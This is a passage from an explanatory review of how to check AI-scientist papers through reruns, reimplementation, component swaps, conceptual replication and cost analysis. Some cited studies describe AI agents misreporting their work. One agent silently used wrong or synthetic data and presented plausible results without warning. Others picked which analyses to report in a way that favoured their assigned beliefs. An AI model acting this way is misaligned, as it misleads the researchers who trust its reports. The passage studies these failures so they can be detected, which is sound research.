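Combining programs still helped. The average number of failures per million inputs fell from 387 for one program to 131 for a majority vote of three. But the worst groups of three still failed on 419 inputs, because a vote can't correct a mistake that two of the three programs share.

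Tests on multiple-choice questions also show that language models make similar mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on one set of questions with four possible answers. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% if they had picked among the three wrong answers at random. Some wrong answers are more tempting than others, so people would probably agree more than 33% of the time too. Models from the same developer agreed more often, and so did more accurate models, even across developers. Replacing an old model with a more accurate one may therefore make two checks less independent.

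The choice of models can still greatly affect how often they make the same mistake. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) measures how often two models give the same wrong answer, as a share of the cases in which at least one of them is wrong. For four pairs of models on difficult science questions, this share ranged from 2.1% to 46.5%. None of these tests involved rebuilding a paper's method, so the exact percentages may not apply to that task.

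This correlation makes shared mistakes more likely. Suppose each of two reimplementations has a 30% chance of misreading an ambiguous sentence. If they are independent, both will misread it 9% of the time. If the second makes the same choice as the first in half of all cases and chooses independently in the rest, that figure rises to 19.5%. The checker is then more than twice as likely to see two matching results that contradict a correct paper.

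Reimplementation can also miss an ambiguity in the description if both implementers make the same guess about what it means. The film-review paper specifies training in order of "length" without defining the term. An AI scientist could easily use Python's built-in `len`, which counts characters when applied to text. If the same model later reimplements the method, it may well use `len` again and get the published number. The check would pass, but a reader who counted words could get a different result.

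Using a model from another developer should reduce this risk, though the missile-interceptor experiment suggests it won't eliminate it. Having the reimplementing agent list its assumptions, as Paper-replication does, would also help. A checker who sees "length means characters" on that list can look for the definition in the paper and find it missing, even when the numbers agree.

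## Finding which undocumented choice causes a mismatch

When a rerun gives the reported number and a reimplementation doesn't, the two programs probably differ in some way that affects the result. The checker then has to find that difference.

In an invented example, an AI scientist's paper describes a classifier that sorts customer emails into twelve topics. It claims that an extra layer for the subject line raises accuracy from 81.0% to 84.1%. A rerun of the version with the extra layer gives 84.0, but a reimplementation gives 79.6. The missing 4.4 points could have five causes:

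- The code contradicts the text. For example, the extra layer might also read the sender's address.
- The original scripts contain hidden preprocessing.
- The paper leaves out a default setting, and the new program uses a different one.
- One of the programs had a lucky or unlucky run.
- The checker made a mistake.

Suwannik (2026), in *Applying an Agentic Coding Tool for Improving Published Algorithm Implementations*, had Claude Code reproduce and then try to improve eleven published algorithms. The agent sometimes picked the wrong dataset files or used synthetic data, and it presented plausible results without warning, which can make such mistakes hard to spot. Other problems came from the original papers, whose code didn't always match their text.

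### Finding where the programs diverge

The checker starts by running both programs with several new seeds. Suppose five runs of the original average 84.0 and five runs of the new program average 79.6, each with a standard deviation of 0.4. The standard error of the difference is 0.4 × √(2/5), or about 0.25, so chance can't explain a gap of 4.4. If the original averaged only 81 with new seeds, the published number probably came from a lucky run.

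Five runs can still mislead if a method is unstable. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning that Matters*, Henderson, Islam and colleagues (2017) studied reinforcement learning, which trains a program by rewarding good actions. They trained the same program ten times, changing only the random seed, and split the runs into two groups of five. The groups' average learning curves differed significantly (p = 0.0016). There are 126 ways to split ten runs like this, and some will show a difference by chance, so the p-value may exaggerate the evidence for a difference. But a checker who makes only five runs could easily get an unrepresentative group.

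Rerunning a program with new seeds repeats the training but leaves the choices in the code unchanged. Those choices can differ each time an agent writes the code, as they did in Kohler and colleagues' repeated runs and in the data analyses in *Same Prompt, Different Outcomes* (2026). If an agent writes the reimplementation twice, and the two versions score 83.8 and 79.6, comparing them may reveal which choice affects the score before anyone looks at the original code.

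Next, the checker compares what the two programs produce at each stage, in order. In the email example, the comparison might look like this:

| Stage | Original | Reimplementation |
|---|---|---|
| Emails loaded | 40,000 | 40,000 |
| Emails set aside for testing | 4,000 | the same 4,000 |
| Emails in each topic | same | same |
| Average words per email | 62 | 148 |
| Loss at the first training step | 2.49 | 2.48 |

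The programs first differ in the length of the emails. The original preparation script deletes earlier messages quoted in a reply, which the paper doesn't mention. The label counts match here, but checking them is still worthwhile because it would have exposed the ReproBridge loader that gave every validation photograph the same label.

The loss at the first step is a quick test of the model and the loss formula. An untrained classifier gives each of the twelve topics a probability of about 1/12, so the standard loss should start near ln 12, or 2.48. For a stricter test, the checker can give both programs the same starting weights and processed emails, and turn off all randomness. The first losses should then agree to several decimal places. If they do but the losses at the second step differ, the programs update their weights differently.

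In the example, the paper gives a learning rate of 0.001, and the new program uses that rate throughout. The original program raises the rate from near zero to 0.001 and then gradually lowers it.

Following the data like this is safer than working through a fixed list of possible causes. *ForkSCOPE* (2026) cites an analysis of agent-written studies in which about a third of 1,120 recovered decisions didn't fit a fixed set of categories. One of those decisions changed a study's conclusion.

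### Exchanging components

Two programs can differ in dozens of harmless ways, so finding a difference doesn't show that it caused the mismatch. Kohler and colleagues found that judging the cause by eye is unreliable. Swapping components between the programs directly measures each component's effect on the mismatch.

Scoring takes the least compute to swap because it needs no new training. The checker runs the original scoring script on the new program's saved predictions. In the example, the score stays at 79.6, so the scoring doesn't cause the mismatch.

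The checker then trains the new program with emails from the original preparation script, next with the original learning-rate schedule, and finally with both. Each number below is an average over five seeds.

| Preprocessing | Learning-rate schedule | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| new | new | 79.6 |
| original | new | 81.1 |
| new | original | 80.4 |
| original | original | 84.0 |

With both original components, the new program matches the rerun, so together they account for the whole gap. But preprocessing alone adds only 1.5 points and the schedule alone adds only 0.8. The other 2.1 points come from an *interaction*, meaning that the effect of one component depends on the other:

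84.0 − 81.1 − 80.4 + 79.6 = 2.1

A falling learning rate might let the classifier pick up finer details late in training, which would help more once the quoted messages are gone.

Because preprocessing and the schedule interact, the credit each one gets depends on which is exchanged first. Exchanging preprocessing first attributes 1.5 points to it and the remaining 2.9 to the schedule. Exchanging the schedule first attributes 0.8 points to it and 3.6 to preprocessing. Both splits are correct, but they would lead checkers to name different main causes. Averaging over the two orders gives 2.55 points for preprocessing and 1.85 for the schedule, which is a fair division but hides that neither component has much effect alone. It is better to report the scores for all four combinations.

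The number of combinations doubles with every component, so testing them all for nine components would require 512 programs. An approach that needs fewer programs is to add the original components to the new program one at a time, and separately replace each one in the original program with its new counterpart. That takes at most 20 programs for nine components, including the two unmodified ones. If adding a component gains as much as replacing it loses, it probably doesn't interact much with the others. In the example, adding the original preprocessing gains 1.5 points but replacing it loses 3.6, which shows that preprocessing interacts with other components.

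Interactions need more runs than simple differences because they combine the random variation of four averages. With a standard deviation of 0.4 and five seeds, the standard error of the interaction is about 0.36. An interaction of 2.1 points is clear, but one of 0.5 could easily be chance.

Preprocessing may change the test as well as the training. For example, deleting quoted messages from the test emails could make them easier to sort. The checker can test for this by cleaning only the training emails in one run and only the test emails in another.

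### Code-level details in reinforcement learning

Reinforcement-learning researchers learned before 2025 that small details of code can matter a lot. Henderson and colleagues ran three public implementations of an algorithm called TRPO with the same settings. On a task where a simulated two-legged "cheetah" has to run, the average rewards were 1,939, 834 and 205. The lowest-scoring implementation scored highest on another task, so it wasn't simply broken. *How to Make Deep RL Work in Practice* (2020) points out that Henderson and colleagues didn't investigate which details caused the differences.

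In *Implementation Matters in Deep Policy Gradients*, Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2020) examined how undocumented choices affected TRPO and its successor, PPO. Both algorithms are designed to limit how much each update changes the program's behaviour. PPO does this by clipping, which removes the incentive for changes beyond a set limit, and researchers widely credited clipping for PPO's better results. But the standard PPO code also contained nine details that the PPO paper mentioned briefly or not at all, such as rescaling the rewards and gradually lowering the learning rate.

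Engstrom and colleagues tested each algorithm with and without such details, training at least 80 agents for each score. These are the average rewards for a simulated humanoid robot:

| Algorithm | Without the details | With the details |
|---|---|---|
| TRPO | 586 | 1,030 |
| PPO | 674 | 806 |

Standard PPO beats plain TRPO by 220 points. If the algorithm changes first, switching to PPO adds 88 points and the details add 132. If the details come first, they add 444 points and switching to PPO then loses 224. This is the same problem as in the email example, except that here the effect of switching to PPO also changes sign.

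The details helped in all six comparisons, across three tasks and both algorithms, while switching algorithms sometimes helped and sometimes hurt. A version of PPO without clipping scored about the same as standard PPO on the humanoid task but clearly worse on a walking task. Clipping may therefore help, but the evidence doesn't show that it accounts for most of PPO's performance.

In this experiment, Engstrom and colleagues tuned the settings separately for each version, and the improved TRPO had one extra detail that doesn't apply to PPO. These differences could affect the exact numbers, particularly the 1,030, but they probably don't explain why the details helped every time.

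### Preprocessing that changes the score

Text processing can change a score even if the model's output stays the same. BLEU, a standard measure of machine translation, counts the words and short phrases that a translation shares with a human reference. The score depends on how the scoring program splits the text into words, including how it handles punctuation and compounds.

*A Call for Clarity in Reporting BLEU Scores* (Post, 2018) scored the same translations after processing them in several common ways. The German-to-English score ranged from 31.2 to 33.0, a difference larger than many of the improvements papers reported. Replacing rare words with a placeholder in both the translation and the reference raised an English-to-Finnish score from 22.2 to 25.4. Post couldn't determine with certainty which method four of seven influential papers had used. The test data could also be ambiguous,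 since one popular English–German test set had two versions, with 2,737 and 3,004 sentences.

*Code to Comment "Translation"* (2020) gives an extreme example from software that writes comments for code. Changing how the text was split moved one score by more than 15 points under one version of BLEU and by nearly 40 under another.

Post's solution was SacreBLEU, a program that downloads the reference translations, does its own text processing and prints a short record of its settings. *TensorBLEU* (2025) calls it the gold standard for published scores. An AI scientist can remove this source of mismatch by using such a program and including the record in the paper.

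Preprocessing can also leak information from the test data into training. *Leakage and the reproducibility crisis in machine-learning-based science* (Kapoor and Narayanan, 2023) examined 12 papers on predicting civil wars that came with complete code and data. Four claimed that complex machine-learning models did much better than logistic regression, a simpler, decades-old statistical method. Only those four contained leakage. After Kapoor and Narayanan corrected the errors, the advantage disappeared in three of the papers and shrank from 0.14 to 0.01 in the fourth, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

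One of the four papers filled in missing values using the training and test data together. A rerun would repeat this step. A reimplementer who split the data first and filled in missing values using only the training data would probably get a lower score, and might wrongly suspect a mistake in the new code. If swapping the preprocessing removes the difference in scores, the checker should find out whether the original step used the test data.

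In the civil-war papers, leakage also interacted with model type. It affected both kinds of model, but the complex ones picked up the false patterns more easily, and the papers attributed the difference to the models. According to Princeton University's *Leakage and the Reproducibility Crisis in ML-based Science*, nobody could have found these errors by reading the papers. That page, which Kapoor and Narayanan maintain, listed 648 affected papers in 30 fields by May 2024. The list collects known problems, so it can't show how common leakage is.

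### When reasonable analysts disagree

Sometimes neither program contains a mistake, and the text allows several reasonable analyses. *Many-analyst studies* measure how the choice of analysis affects the result by having many people or teams test the same hypothesis on the same data.

Before 2025, studies of this kind used human analysts. *Many AI Analysts, One Dataset* (Bertran, Fogliato and Wu, 2026) describes a 2018 study in which 29 teams examined whether football referees give more red cards to players with darker skin. Twenty teams found significant evidence that they do, and nine didn't. In a 2022 study, 73 teams testing a hypothesis about immigration and social policy disagreed even on the direction of the effect.

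Agents now make such studies much easier to run. Gao and Xiao (2026), in *When AI Analysts Disagree*, gave 150 Claude Code agents ten years of trading data for a large US stock fund and six hypotheses to test. To test whether trading volume had grown, some agents measured it in dollars and typically found a rise of 6.1% a year, while others counted shares and typically found a fall of 4.6%. The choice of measure explained 95% of the variance in the estimates. For a hypothesis about trading costs, the most influential choice explained only 14%, so a mismatch doesn't always have one main cause.

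The choice can also depend on the model. Only 60 of the 150 Claude agents counted shares, compared with 34 of 35 OpenAI agents. If the original analysis also counted shares, nearly all the OpenAI agents would match it on this choice, which would hide the gap in the description, as with "length" in the film-review paper.

Bertran and colleagues measured more directly how much a description leaves open. They gave agents one human team's documented method from the red-card study and let them fill in the rest. The agents' estimates clustered around the team's original result, so the missing details seem not to have mattered much. A wide spread would have suggested that the description left out something important. The result calls for some caution because the study is famous, and some agents in early tests recalled its published findings instead of analysing the data.

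Gao and Xiao also examined ten published papers from a management journal. One agent listed the choices in each analysis, another judged which alternatives were defensible before seeing any results, and a third ran the 1,755 resulting combinations. The runs reproduced the original estimates for every paper. In eight papers, at least some of the alternatives supported the published conclusion, but changing a single choice shifted the share that supported it by at least 15 percentage points.

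The papers often didn't discuss the choices that mattered most. Five papers made specific assurances that their own data or output contradicted. One stated that grouping the data differently when calculating standard errors left the results unchanged, but every main result lost significance with that grouping. However, the choices that authors gave reasons for often held up.

These results depend on which alternatives the agents considered reasonable. When a model from another developer repeated the whole process, it reached the same overall verdict on only six of the ten papers. For one paper, 10% of analyses supported the conclusion in the original assessment and 46% did in the repeat, because the other model never proposed an important statistical control.

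An analyst may also choose a method because of the result it gives. In *The Agentic Garden of Forking Paths*, Miao, Pritchard and Zou (2026) gave agents opposing beliefs about questions such as whether immigration weakens support for the welfare state. Each agent tried 100 models in ten rounds and reported one. The two sides' results were nearly identical in the first round but then diverged, and the agents' choice of which model to report widened the gap. An AI reviewer found no major errors in 86% of the reports.

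Bertran and colleagues found that telling agents a hypothesis was plausible or implausible had only a modest effect, unless the researchers also encouraged the agents to look for supporting evidence. The studies' results may differ because Miao and colleagues required a long search, which gave the agents more chances to pick the results they favoured.

Miao and colleagues propose the *m-value* to measure how unusual a reported result is. It is the probability that a plausible analysis of the same data would give a result at least as extreme. If 2 of 40 reimplementations of the email classifier scored 84.1 or more, its estimated m-value would be 0.05.

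In an earlier study of immigration and welfare, 13.5% of the human analyses had an m-value below 0.05, which could be a sign of selective reporting. But Gao and Xiao found that agents explore a narrower range of methods than people do, so some ordinary human analyses may look extreme by comparison. In machine learning, unusually good engineering can also produce a score high enough to give a low m-value.

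### What the cause means for the claim

Even after the checker has explained the 4.4-point gap, the claim about the extra layer remains open, because it depends on a comparison with the same classifier without the layer. The checker therefore has to apply the exchanged components to both classifiers. These are three invented outcomes:

| Preprocessing and schedule, same for both classifiers | With the layer | Without the layer | Conclusion |
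|---|---|---|---|
| new preprocessing and new schedule | 79.6 | 76.5 | the claim holds, but the description is incomplete |
| original preprocessing and original schedule | 84.0 | 83.9 | the layer gets credit for other components |
| original schedule, slightly different rule for deleting quotes | 81.9 | 82.3 | the result is fragile |

In the top row, the layer still adds 3.1 points, so the authors only need to describe the preprocessing and schedule. Many problems with BLEU are like this, as long as a paper scores all its systems the same way. If it copies a competitor's score from another paper, the comparison itself may be wrong.

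The result in the middle row could occur if the original code cleaned the emails and varied the learning rate only for the classifier with the extra layer. The reported gain would then be real but have little to do with the layer. PPO's clipping is a partial example of this. The civil-war papers are a worse case, because the uncredited component was an error and the gain disappeared when it was corrected.

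In the bottom row, a small, reasonable change reverses the comparison. The claim may still hold if there is a good reason to prefer the original rule, but the paper should then give that reason and limit the claim to cases where the rule applies.

### Does the paper or the code define the method?

If the text and the code disagree, there is a good argument for treating the code as the true method, because it produced the results. Henderson and colleagues recommend that new versions of an algorithm match the results of the original code where it is available. Shared code can even define a measurement. Researchers who build programs to analyse sentence grammar have for decades compared scores with the same scoring program, evalb, which sets rules such as whether to count punctuation. Post modelled SacreBLEU on this practice.

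The opposite view treats the paper as the standard. Baumgärtner and Gurevych define a discrepancy this way, even though they recognise that authors may have simplified the text or changed the code later. Readers judge the idea in the paper, and people who use it elsewhere usually won't copy every quirk of the script. Kapoor and Narayanan add that if getting the same numbers from the same code were enough, a result produced by a bug would count as reproducible.

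The code is better evidence than the text of which experiment produced the 84.1. But the claim that the subject-line layer helps is about the method described in the text, and reproducing the number with the code doesn't settle it. Unlike Evalb and SacreBLEU, which whole fields agreed to use, a script from one paper isn't a shared standard, and some of its steps may be accidental.

Rewriting the paper to match the code is therefore only sometimes enough. Adding a sentence about quoted messages and another about the learning rate would make the email paper's description accurate. But if the classifier without the layer scores 83.9 under the same conditions, the paper would also have to withdraw its claim that the layer helps.

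## Testing the claim with new data or a new design

Suppose someone corrects the stale number in the film-review paper and adds the 400-word filter to the method section, and short-first training still leads by about 2 points. A rerun and a reimplementation now both match the paper's results, but the duplicate reviews and the unequal tuning remain. A conceptual replication could expose these problems by changing the data, the measures or the design.

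### From a claim to a test

The checker first writes down the claim without the details of its implementation. For example, if the result is that short-first training scored 2 points higher on one file, the claim is that a text classifier learns better if it sees short examples before long ones. The paper may not specify whether that applies to film reviews, all reviews or all text. In such cases, FORRT's guide treats the claim as broad, as most readers probably would.

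Next, the checker works out what else should happen if the claim is true. Short-first training should also help with product reviews, and the classifier should need fewer examples to reach a given accuracy. Long-first training should help less, or not at all. If it helps just as much, the benefit may come from grouping reviews of similar length rather than from starting with the short ones.

The new data and measures have to suit the claim. For example, product reviews of nearly all the same length couldn't test it. Both classifiers also need the same amount of tuning this time.

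Finally, before running anything, the checker decides what would count against the claim. Nosek and Errington (2020), in *What is replication?*, define a replication as a study in which success would raise confidence in the earlier claim and failure would lower it. They think many studies called conceptual replications don't meet the second condition, because researchers would treat a failure as, at most, a limit on where the claim applies.

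For the product reviews, the checker might plan ten runs of each classifier. If scores vary between runs with a standard deviation of 0.5, the 95% interval for the difference extends about 0.47 points either side. The result could count as support for the claim if the whole interval is above 1 point (half the reported advantage), as evidence against it if the whole interval is below 1 point, and otherwise as inconclusive. This interval covers only the variation between training runs, so testing a claim about text in general would need several datasets.

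Whether a replication counts as a success can depend heavily on the criterion used. *Investigating the replicability of the social and behavioural sciences* (2026) used thirteen methods to judge whether a replication had succeeded, and the estimated success rates ranged from 28.6% to 74.8%. A checker who picks the criterion after seeing the results could choose one that favors a particular conclusion.

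### Flaws that careful repetition copies

Social psychologists have long known that repeating a study faithfully can preserve its flaws. Crandall and Sherman (2016), in *On the scientific superiority of conceptual replications for scientific progress*, describe a 1961 thesis by James Stoner, who found that people favoured riskier choices after discussing a set of stories as a group. Dozens of researchers spent a decade studying this "risky shift", many of them using Stoner's stories. The effect was real but tied to those stories, which happened to favour risk. In 1969, Serge Moscovici and Marisa Zavalloni used different materials and showed that discussion makes a group more extreme in whichever direction it already leans.

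Their other example is a flaw in the design. In 1956, Jack Brehm found that after people choose between two items, they rate the chosen one higher and the rejected one lower than before. Many laboratories repeated the result, and one group found it in monkeys. In 2010, Keith Chen and Jane Risen pointed out that participants sort themselves into groups by choosing. A choice can reveal a preference that the first rating measured imprecisely, so the ratings can move apart even if nobody's preferences change. Every repetition that followed Brehm's design had the same problem.

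### Random rewards and leaked test problems

Developers often train language models on mathematics by giving a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. In 2025, Rulin Shao and colleagues assigned the rewards at random instead. According to *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of such training, random rewards raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's accuracy on the MATH-500 test by 21.4 points, compared with 29.1 points for correct rewards. Someone could easily conclude from this that random rewards improve mathematical reasoning.

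In *Reasoning or Memorization?*, Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) repeated the experiment with the same setup and also saw a clear gain on MATH-500. But random rewards did little for a Llama model or made it worse. They considered two explanations. Qwen might be so good at mathematics that even noisy training helps it, or its training data might have included the test problems. If the first explanation was right, random rewards should also help on problems that couldn't have been in that data.

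In the first test for memorisation, models received only the opening 60% of each problem. Qwen2.5-Math-7B reproduced the rest word for word for 54.6% of the MATH-500 problems and answered 53.6% correctly, while Llama3.1-8B reproduced the rest for 3.8%. On LiveMathBench, a newer test, Qwen completed none of the problems and answered 2% correctly. Qwen's high accuracy on MATH-500 therefore partly reflects recall.

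It also partly measures formatting. Before any training, the model scored much higher when the researchers left out the standard chat format, and much of the apparent gain from training only brought it up to that score.

Wu and colleagues then generated new arithmetic problems with up to 20 steps from whole numbers, fractions, squares and cubes. The answers were often long decimals, which a model rarely gets exactly right, so they replaced the all-or-nothing reward with a graded one:

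r = 1 − 0.5 × min(|a − b|, 1) − 0.5 × min(|a − b| / (|b| + ε), 1)

Here a is the model's answer, b is the correct answer, and ε is a tiny number that prevents division by zero. The formula subtracts up to half a point for absolute error and up to half a point for relative error.

They trained Qwen on 700 problems and tested it on another 300, with separate experiments for five-step and ten-step problems. Correct rewards steadily improved its score. Random rewards made training unstable and produced at best small gains on the five-step problems, which faded on the ten-step ones. Rewarding wrong answers quickly ruined performance.

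Besides being new, the problems differ from MATH-500 in that they are pure arithmetic and use a different form of reward. But the gain from correct rewards shows that the model could improve under these conditions, so the failure of random rewards is informative.

Wu and colleagues also explain how random rewards could bring out memorised answers. Like PPO, the training method uses clipping, with limits 20% above and below the previous probability of each token (a word or part of one). When rewards are random, clipping on average pushes a probability up if it has fallen below the lower limit and down if it has risen above the upper one. A token with a probability of 0.5 has limits of 0.4 and 0.6, so it can be pushed either way. For a token at 0.85, the upper limit is 1.02, which no probability can reach, so it can only be pushed up. Outputs that were already likely therefore become more likely,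 including memorised answers.

Researchers still disagree about why random rewards raise Qwen's MATH-500 score. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) supports the memorisation account and found the same pattern in the newer Qwen3-8B, but not in Llama or OLMo models. Shao and colleagues proposed that clipping strengthens Qwen's habit of reasoning in the style of computer code. A third group argues that the clipping effect is too small to matter and reports gains in models outside the Qwen family. *Checking the Checkers* considers the question open, but reports that the original gains largely vanished on problems from a 2025 mathematics competition. The higher MATH-500 score is therefore poor evidence that random rewards improve Qwen's reasoning.

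### What a failure can mean

The physicist Pierre Duhem pointed out in 1906 that an experiment never tests an idea alone, because it also tests the methods researchers chose to represent the idea. If short-first training does nothing for product reviews, the claim may be false or true only of some kinds of text, or the new experiment may be a bad test.

Further experiments can help separate these possibilities. The checker could remove the duplicates from the film reviews and tune both classifiers equally. If the advantage disappears, the original result probably came from those faults. If it remains on film reviews but doesn't appear on several sets of product reviews, the claim was too broad. To find out whether the product-review experiment can detect improvements at all, the checker could make a change that ought to help, such as doubling the training data. If that doesn't raise the score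 either, the experiment probably can't.

Researchers can take years to recognise that a claim is narrower than it first seemed. Otto Loewi showed that a nerve in frogs releases a chemical that slows the heart. Nosek and Errington recount that later attempts to repeat the result failed, including some of Loewi's own, until researchers realised that the season mattered. Loewi had used winter frogs, and the hearts of summer frogs are much less sensitive to the chemical.

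Even careful researchers can't always predict which details of a design will matter. FORRT's guide describes a 2020 project by Justin Landy and colleagues in which separate teams designed their own studies to test the same hypotheses. Some teams reached opposite conclusions, although nothing in the theories they were testing implied that the differences in design should matter.

A failed test should count more against a claim when a true claim would have been more likely to pass. Suppose a checker thinks a claim has an even chance of being true, and a false claim would pass the test 5% of the time.

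| Chance that a true claim passes | Probability that the claim is true after a pass | After a failure |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 95% | 10% |
| 50% | 91% | 34% |

A pass is strong evidence in both rows, but a failure is much weaker evidence if the test often misses true effects.

### Are failures too easy to dismiss?

The psychologists Harold Pashler and Christine Harris used this asymmetry to criticise conceptual replication in *Is the Replicability Crisis Overblown?* (2012). People take notice when a close repetition fails, but when a test with a new method fails, the researchers tend to blame the method, try something else and publish nothing. The successes do get published, so the literature can fill with apparent support for an effect that doesn't exist.

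If twenty teams test a false claim in different ways, each with a 5% chance of a false positive, there is a 64% chance that at least one will get a false positive it could publish. An AI scientist could try all twenty variations itself and report only the one that worked, much as it might report the best of several runs.

Crandall and Sherman reply that people can dismiss close repetitions too. When well-known experiments on unconscious influence failed to replicate, their defenders pointed to small differences in method. Crandall and Sherman think anyone who blames a failure on an overlooked condition should have to test it. They also want journals to publish failed conceptual replications, and researchers to try out new measures beforehand and check that the experiment changed what it was meant to change.

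They also argue that repeating a method can't answer doubts about it. Ole Rømer estimated the speed of light in the 1670s from the timing of eclipses of one of Jupiter's moons, but his critics remained unpersuaded after years of further observations. Scientists accepted that light has a finite speed after James Bradley got a similar figure in 1729 from the apparent motion of stars.

Pashler and Harris are right about the danger, and Crandall and Sherman concede that the temptation to explain away a failure is stronger when the methods differ more. But their remedies address the problem and should be easier to apply in computing than in psychology. A checker can run the new measure on the original data, or the original code on the new data, to find out which change made the effect disappear. The checker can also register the criterion and publish the result whatever it is.

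### What agents have done so far

Nguyen, Obadage and colleagues (2026), in *ReplicatorBench*, tested whether agents could carry out replications with new data. They used 39 claims from the social and behavioural sciences that human teams had already tested this way. Twenty had met the criteria for success that the teams set in advance, and 19 hadn't. An agent had to extract the details of the original study, search the web for new data, write a plan, run the analysis and decide whether the claim had passed. These counts are calculated from the published percentages:

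| Model | Found at least one needed data source (of 19 studies) | Found all of them (of 19) | Agreed with the human verdict (of 39 claims) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 12 | 3 | 30 |
| o3 | 11 | 3 | 26 |
| GPT-4o | 11 | 2 | 24 |
| GPT-5-mini | 11 | 3 | 19 |

GPT-5 gave 30 correct verdicts (76.9%), clearly better than the 20 it would have got by passing every claim. With so few claims, though, the 95% interval is wide, from about 62% to 87%.

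The verdicts also don't show that an agent can do the whole job. Nguyen and colleagues supplied data for the analysis that people had collected and packaged, so a failed search didn't affect the later stages. The agents in the table also had the replication code. When GPT-5 had to write its own, it agreed with the human verdicts less often. The agents could read the original paper and its results throughout, as Kohler and colleagues note.

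In another benchmark, *FIRE-Bench*, Wang, Bai and colleagues (2026) had agents design the experiments themselves. For each of 30 published findings about how language models behave, they gave agents the research question, the datasets and the measure of success, but withheld the experimental design and the conclusion. One question was how a model's accuracy depends on where the relevant information appears in a long input. The published finding was that accuracy is highest when the information is at the start or end and lowest when it is in the middle.

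A language model broke each agent's conclusion into separate claims and compared them with the published findings. The score, F1, combines precision P (the share of the agent's claims that match) and recall R (the share of the published findings that the agent recovered):

F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

Claude Code with Claude Sonnet 4 scored highest, averaging 46.7 out of 100, and Codex with GPT-5 scored 41.9. Results varied a lot between runs. On one task, Claude Code averaged 66.7 over three runs with a standard deviation of 47.1, which is what two perfect scores and a zero would give.

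Agents did worst when the experiment needed careful controls. One published study tested whether language models treat patients differently by race. Its researchers removed every sign of race from the medical notes and then added back a single label, so that only the label differed. All the agents skipped the first step and added labels to notes that still contained other clues to race. Two agents scored zero in every run.

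Wang, Bai and colleagues ran most of these experiments in August 2025, so the scores probably understate what current agents can do. Agents were also scored against the published finding as if it were correct, so one that found a real error in a paper would lose points. On the medical task, however, the agents' designs were clearly worse than the original. A checker using an agent this way should inspect the controls in the agent's design before treating a failure as evidence against the paper.

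No study seems to have tested the claims of AI scientists' papers at scale with new data or new designs. *PaperBenchX* uses claims from the published literature, and Falck and colleagues had their agents recreate figures from existing papers, some from as early as 1990. Tests of agent-written papers are mostly single cases, such as Yamada and colleagues' test of the arithmetic network with larger numbers, so there is still no good estimate of how often an AI scientist's claims hold beyond the data it used.

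## What each check costs and in what order to run them

Running a check means paying for the agent's tokens and for computing, which is mostly GPU time. The checker also has to wait for an answer, and experts have to plan the check and review what the agent did. If the result disagrees with the paper, someone then has to work out why. Published figures mostly cover the token charges, which are the easiest part of the cost to count and often not the largest.

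### Reading

In *ReproRepo* (2026), GPT-5.5 running in Codex audited conference papers against their code repositories for an average of $1.26 to $1.53 per paper, depending on the conference. Under the looser of two matching rules, its findings matched 47% to 58% of the problems people had reported on GitHub, and under the stricter rule they matched 12% to 25%.

Those prices don't include the time someone spends following up the findings. When Wang and colleagues had agents compare the text and code of the 36 ReproBridge papers, the agents recorded 238 contradictions, about 6.6 per paper. One paper gives a learning rate of 10⁻⁴ where its code uses 10⁻³. A reader can confirm that mismatch in a minute, but judging whether it matters takes longer. If an expert spends ten minutes on each contradiction, at an assumed $60 an hour, the review costs about $66 per paper, roughly fifty times the model's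 charge.

Reading therefore mainly takes expert attention. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (2026) similarly argues that the scarce resource in research generally is the attention needed to decide which results to trust. It cites an agent that tried to reproduce calculations from 111 computational-physics papers and raised substantive concerns about roughly two fifths of them, which left more than 40 papers for someone to think about.

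### Rerunning

The cheapest automated reruns aren't worth much. *PaperRepro* (2026) lists three general-purpose agents that rated the reproducibility of social-science papers on a four-level scale, given the original code and data. The agents cost $1.20 to $2.03 per paper and gave the right rating 10.7% to 21.4% of the time, compared with 25% for picking a level at random.

More thorough checks cost more. *FactReview* (2026), a system that reviews papers and tries to run their experiments, used $3.20 of model time per paper across 300 papers. For those where it completed an experiment, the total came to $14.40. ReproBridge's agents had a larger job, with about 29 results to obtain for the average paper. Dividing their total API charges by 36 gives the cost per paper:

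| Agent | Original repository | Repaired package | Rounds to recover the cost of the packages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | $11 | $9 | 77 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | $88 | $70 | 8 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | $48 | $37 | 13 |
| Claude Opus 5 | $97 | $80 | 9 |

These figures include failed attempts but leave out GPU time, the audit of each result, and the work of the people who made the reference runs. GPU time could easily cost more than the rest. Each agent had eight H100s, which are powerful data-centre GPUs, for up to 24 hours per paper. At $2 per GPU-hour, the rate *RECLAIM* (Salunkhe, Ding and colleagues, 2026) uses for the same hardware, the full allowance would cost $384. Many experiments need far less, and some need no GPU.

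The computing time a check needs is also hard to predict from the paper. RECLAIM gives agents 100 papers from the 2025 NeurIPS conference, each with a fixed computing budget, but Salunkhe and colleagues could take only 20 of the 100 budget estimates directly from the papers. A larger budget doesn't necessarily help. Failed attempts used an average of 29% of their budgets. At the largest budget, 96 GPU-hours, 48 attempts used 6.2% of their available computing time, and only one succeeded.

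The cheapest agent can become expensive once someone has to investigate its failures. When working from the original repositories, Gemini cost $3,088 less than Opus 5 over the 36 papers but failed on about 222 more results. Opus is therefore cheaper overall if investigating each extra failure costs more than about $14, or 14 minutes at $60 an hour. Failures often share a cause, such as one broken installation, so the break-even point per investigation is higher. If each investigation covered all the results from one experiment, 2.7 on average, the break-even point would be about $37, or 37 minutes, which still isn't much time to find out why an experiment failed.

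The repaired packages cost $139.61 each to build in API charges, or $5,026 for all 36. Wang and colleagues calculate how many rounds of reruns would recover this as

n = C / (c₁ − c₂), rounded up

where C is the cost of building the packages, and c₁ and c₂ are the costs of one round from the original repositories and from the packages. A round means rerunning all 36 papers. They give results for the three Claude models, and the same formula gives 77 for Gemini. The calculation leaves out GPU time, audits and maintenance. A checker who plans to rerun a paper once shouldn't build a package just to save on API charges, though the higher success rate might justify it.

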